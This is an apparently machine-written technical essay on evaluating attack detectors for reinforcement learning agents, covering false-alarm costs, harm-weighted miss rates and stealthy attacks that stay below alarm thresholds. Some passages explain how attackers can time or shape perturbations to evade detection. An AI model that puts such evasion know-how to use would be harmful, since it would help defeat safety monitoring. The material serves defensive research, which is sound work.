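| Defence | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visual foresight | 0% | 100% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
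| Robust training | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AD³ with suspension | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a limit of 0.01, the robustly trained agent lost no games either, and the other results were almost the same.

AD³'s losing rate of 0% is the share of attacks it misses, because the undefended agent loses every attacked game. The other two defences have a harder task, because they must keep the agent playing well enough to win. AD³ can't raise an alarm in Pong before step 580, and a suspended game counts as not lost even if the agent is 20 points behind.

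The losing rate also does not measure false alarms. A detector that suspended every game immediately would have a losing rate of 0% under every attack and in clean play.

To include false suspensions, suppose a win is worth 1, a suspended game 0 and a loss −1. The agent wins every clean game, so a false suspension costs 1. A missed attack also costs 1, because the game ends at −1 instead of 0. Suspension then pays only if it prevents more losses than it cancels wins:

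$$b\,q>(1-b)\,\alpha$$

If attackers interfere in half of all games, a detector that catches every attack is worth using at any false positive rate below 100%. If they interfere in one game in a thousand, the rate must be below 0.1%. AD³'s 24 calibration episodes can only support a limit of 4%, so the Pong results don't establish that suspension would be worthwhile when attacks are rare.

Outside games, the harm from a false suspension can range from minor to disastrous. A warehouse robot can usually stop for a minute, but an aircraft can't stop in flight. When an agent can't stop safely, the operator needs a fallback controller, and the loss from a false alarm is the difference between the agent's performance and the fallback controller's.

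### When the alarm only cleans the observation

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* describes a much milder response. Xiong and colleagues train two networks that process sequences of observations. The detector learns to reconstruct normal observations and flags the latest one if any part of it differs too much from its reconstruction. The denoiser learns to recover original observations from altered ones. When the detector flags an observation, the policy acts on the denoiser's output and the episode continues.

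They tested this on five simulated robots, each with two trained policies. Without an attack, the detectors classified at least 95% of observations correctly. An error rate of up to 5% per step would be far too high if a single flag suspended the episode, but the agents kept 91% to 100% of their usual reward, and eight of the ten kept at least 97%.

The detectors also rarely missed an altered observation. For one policy controlling a hopping robot, the false negative rate was 0.00 under one attack and 0.01 under another, with F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.88. In the remaining tests, the false negative rate was below 0.04 and F1 was above 0.94. An F1 of 0.82 with no misses implies a precision of about 70%, so about three in ten flagged observations were unaltered. Xiong and colleagues describe this as caution. That is reasonable when a false flag only replaces an observation with a close copy, but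 false flags would be much more disruptive if each one stopped the robot.

Detecting an attack doesn't guarantee that the agent will recover from it. One policy for a four-legged robot earned a reward of 5,538 without an attack and −157 under an attack on its estimated rewards. With the defence, it earned 1,042 under attack, recovering only about a fifth of the lost reward, even though the detector missed fewer than 4% of the altered observations. Missing an attack therefore lowered the reward by only 1,199 compared with detecting it, so a better denoiser would raise this robot's reward more than a better detector would.

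### Weighting missed attacks by harm

The cost formula assigns every missed attack the same cost, but some attacks do less harm than others. Some attacks that AD³ missed in Freeway changed few of the agent's actions, and Tekgul and Marchal say the average return remained high under one of them. Counting such an attack the same as one that ruins the agent's performance overstates its importance.

A tester can weight misses by harm. Let $h_i$ be the return that attack $i$ would cost if nobody intervened, and $d_i$ the part of that loss that occurs before the response takes effect. For a missed attack, $d_i=h_i$. The share of harm that the detector fails to prevent is

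$$\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

This also penalizes late alarms, because an alarm after 80% of the damage prevents at most the remaining 20%. To measure $h_i$, the tester runs the attack to the end, records the alarms without acting on them, and compares the return with that of a clean episode from the same random seed.

Weighting missed attacks by the harm they do can make a large difference. In tests of the smaller attacks on CartPole by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the detector missed 13% of the MNP attacks and 20% of the SA-MDP attacks. These rates make the two attacks look like similar problems, but MNP reduced the average return by only 15 points, while SA-MDP reduced it by 491. If missed and detected attacks did equal harm on average, the misses reduced the return by about 2 points per MNP attack and 96 per SA-MDP attack, averaged over all attacks of each type.

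Harm is also a better measure than detection rate when the attacker tries to evade the detector. Xiong and colleagues attacked the detector, the denoiser and the policy together. Compared with ordinary attacks on the defended agent, these attacks reduced reward by up to 28% in some tests and raised it by up to 63% in others. An attack that has to satisfy several aims at once may do less damage, which a detection rate alone wouldn't show.

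Weighting by harm has its own risks. The return may leave out what the operator cares about, such as damage to other people's property. A harmless attack may also be a rehearsal, and detecting it would have warned the operator. The tester should therefore report the ordinary miss rate as well.

### The attacker's gain after detection

Franzmeyer and colleagues combine harm and detection in one score. They measure how much an attack reduces the agent's return, scaled by the clean return and the strongest attack's result. If the detector flags an episode, they set the attacker's gain for that episode to zero.

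The table applies the same idea to their reported averages, without the scaling. Each cell gives the average loss of return before and after removing detected episodes, assuming that missed episodes have the average loss.

| Task | SA-MDP | Divergence-limited | Zero divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 491 → 0 | 489 → 471 | 470 → 455 |
| Pendulum | 1,198 → 0 | 791 → 762 | 1,015 → 985 |
| Hopper | 1,720 → 76 | 1,219 → 1,200 | 279 → 270 |
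| HalfCheetah | 4,238 → 0 | 2,835 → 2,835 | 2,589 → 2,514 |

SA-MDP does the most damage in every task before the adjustment and the least afterwards. Smaller changes to the observations can also do more damage after the adjustment. When the size limit falls from 0.2 to 0.05, SA-MDP's adjusted damage rises from 0 to about 96 in CartPole, from 0 to 144 in Pendulum and from 76 to 103 in Hopper. An attacker who loses everything on detection would therefore choose the smaller changes.

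Under this score, an alarm counts as preventing all the damage, however late it comes. In CartPole, the agent earns one point for each step the pole stays up, so an average return of 9 under SA-MDP means the pole falls after about nine steps. An alarm at the eighth step would count as complete protection but leave almost no time to respond.

The attacker's score also includes no penalty for false alarms, so a detector that always fires would reduce every attacker's score to zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid this by fixing the false positive rate at 3%, but an operator choosing between false positive rates can't use the score alone.

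Setting a detected attacker's gain to zero is meant as a middle ground between an alarm that nobody acts on, which leaves the attacker with the full gain, and an alarm that leads to prosecution, which should count as a loss for the attacker. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that a defender may not always be able to respond.

### The worst attack that stays undetected

Another approach is to assume that the attacker always evades detection and measure how much damage is still possible. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) develops a measure of this kind for facilities such as water treatment plants. The attacker knows the detector and imitates normal operation closely enough to avoid an alarm while gradually pushing the plant towards an unsafe state.

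Researchers who used a water treatment testbed argue that a high detection rate is easy to obtain by testing a detector on the wrong attacks. In the testbed, a controller keeps the water's pH near 7 by switching an acid pump on and off, and a pH below 5 would damage filters and pipes. One attack faked the sensor reading, and another kept the pump running while reporting that it was off. A running sum detected both, while a test of single readings detected only the first. The running sum also easily caught several random attacks, so an ROC curve based on them would have shown perfect detection, but none of these attacks was designed to stay below the threshold.

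Their measure plots the worst damage an undetected attacker can do against the average time between false alarms. The poster version, *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (2016), shows one such plot, with damage in metres and time in minutes. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets an undetected attacker do more damage. The better detector allows less damage at the same frequency of false alarms.

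The four alarm rules compared earlier show how much the choice of rule matters. Each raises an alarm on about 1% of clean 500-step episodes. Suppose the attacker can set every score exactly and the damage is proportional to the sum of the scores.

| Alarm rule | Largest total score without an alarm |
|---|---|
| Any step above 4.1 | 2,050 |
| Three of five steps above 2.16 | No limit |
| Episode mean above 0.104 | 52 |
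| Running sum above 31, allowance 0.1 | 81 |

The any-step rule lets the attacker keep the score at 4.1 for all 500 steps. The window rule sets no limit, because the attacker can make two scores in every five as large as they like. The running sum limits the total to 81, which is its threshold of 31 plus 500 allowances totalling 50. In their comparisons, Urbina and colleagues likewise found that tests that accumulate evidence limit stealthy attacks better than tests of single readings, which most earlier work used. They also found that the damage can depend on the plant's control algorithm as well as the detector.

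This measure needs no base rate or sample of typical attacks, but the tester must know the worst undetected attack. That attack may be easy to calculate from a simple model of a water tank, but for a neural network policy the tester has to search for it, and failing to find a worse attack doesn't prove that none exists. The divergence-limited attack on CartPole gives one point on such a plot. When the detector raises a false alarm in about one of every 31 clean episodes, an attacker who evades detection 96% of the time can remove at least 489 of the agent's 500 points.

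The measure also leaves out attackers who don't mind being caught. Someone who wants to crash a robot once can make a large, obvious change and do all the damage before anyone responds. An operator needs to know how much damage an attacker can do before an alarm as well as without triggering one.

### When nobody knows the base rate

Axelsson calls the base rates in his own calculation subjective, and an operator of a trained agent will rarely have better figures. But choosing between two detectors only requires knowing whether the base rate is above or below the break-even point. For A and B, this is where

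$$\frac{b}{1-b}=\frac{0.05-0.001}{(0.95-0.20)\,C_M}$$

If a miss costs 1,000, B has a lower expected cost than A when attackers interfere in more than about one episode in 15,300. If a miss costs 10, B has the lower expected cost only when they interfere in more than one episode in 154. An operator who believes the true rate is between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 can therefore choose B in the first case and A in the second without a more precise estimate.

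A record with no attacks may not be enough to show which detector to choose. If 10,000 independent episodes contained no attacks, the 95% upper bound on the base rate would be about one in 3,300. That is well above one in 15,300, so B could be the better choice when a miss costs 1,000. The record also has to be reliable, and an operator who finds attacks only through the detector can't count the ones it missed.

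### Attackers who choose when to strike

Attackers can choose when to attack, but a base rate describes attacks as if they arrived at random. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, the attacker alters observations only when the agent's estimate of future reward is low, for example when a running robot is about to fall. Axelsson repeats old advice to try evading a physical alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. A burst of false alarms can therefore make an attack more likely and the response to it less reliable.

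An operator may want a lower threshold when attacks are more likely or more harmful. Suppose all ten attacks fall within 100 important episodes that the operator can identify in advance. If a miss costs 1,000, using B only in those episodes would cost about 505, half as much as using it in every episode. But this is safe only if the attacker has little to gain in the other 9,900 episodes. If the attacker learns of the restriction and moves all ten attacks there, the operator misses them all, at a cost of 10,000.

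The detector can also change the base rate. Suppose an undetected attack gains the attacker $G$ and a detected one costs them a penalty $P$. An attack is worthwhile only if

$$(1-q)\,G>q\,P$$

Detector A catches 20% of attacks, so it deters an attacker only if the penalty is more than four times the gain. Detector B catches 95%, so a penalty of more than a nineteenth of the gain is enough. If B deters every attack, all of its alarms are false and its precision is zero. If an operator removes B because it never catches an attack, the attackers may return.

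An attacker's goal can be to trigger the response to an alarm. If an alarm cancels the game, an opponent who is losing at Pong can add an obvious perturbation to avoid the loss. The detector would record a true positive, but the agent would still miss out on the win. Cancelling the game shouldn't be the automatic response if an attacker can profit from it. Switching to a cleaned observation or a trusted sensor would give the attacker less to gain.
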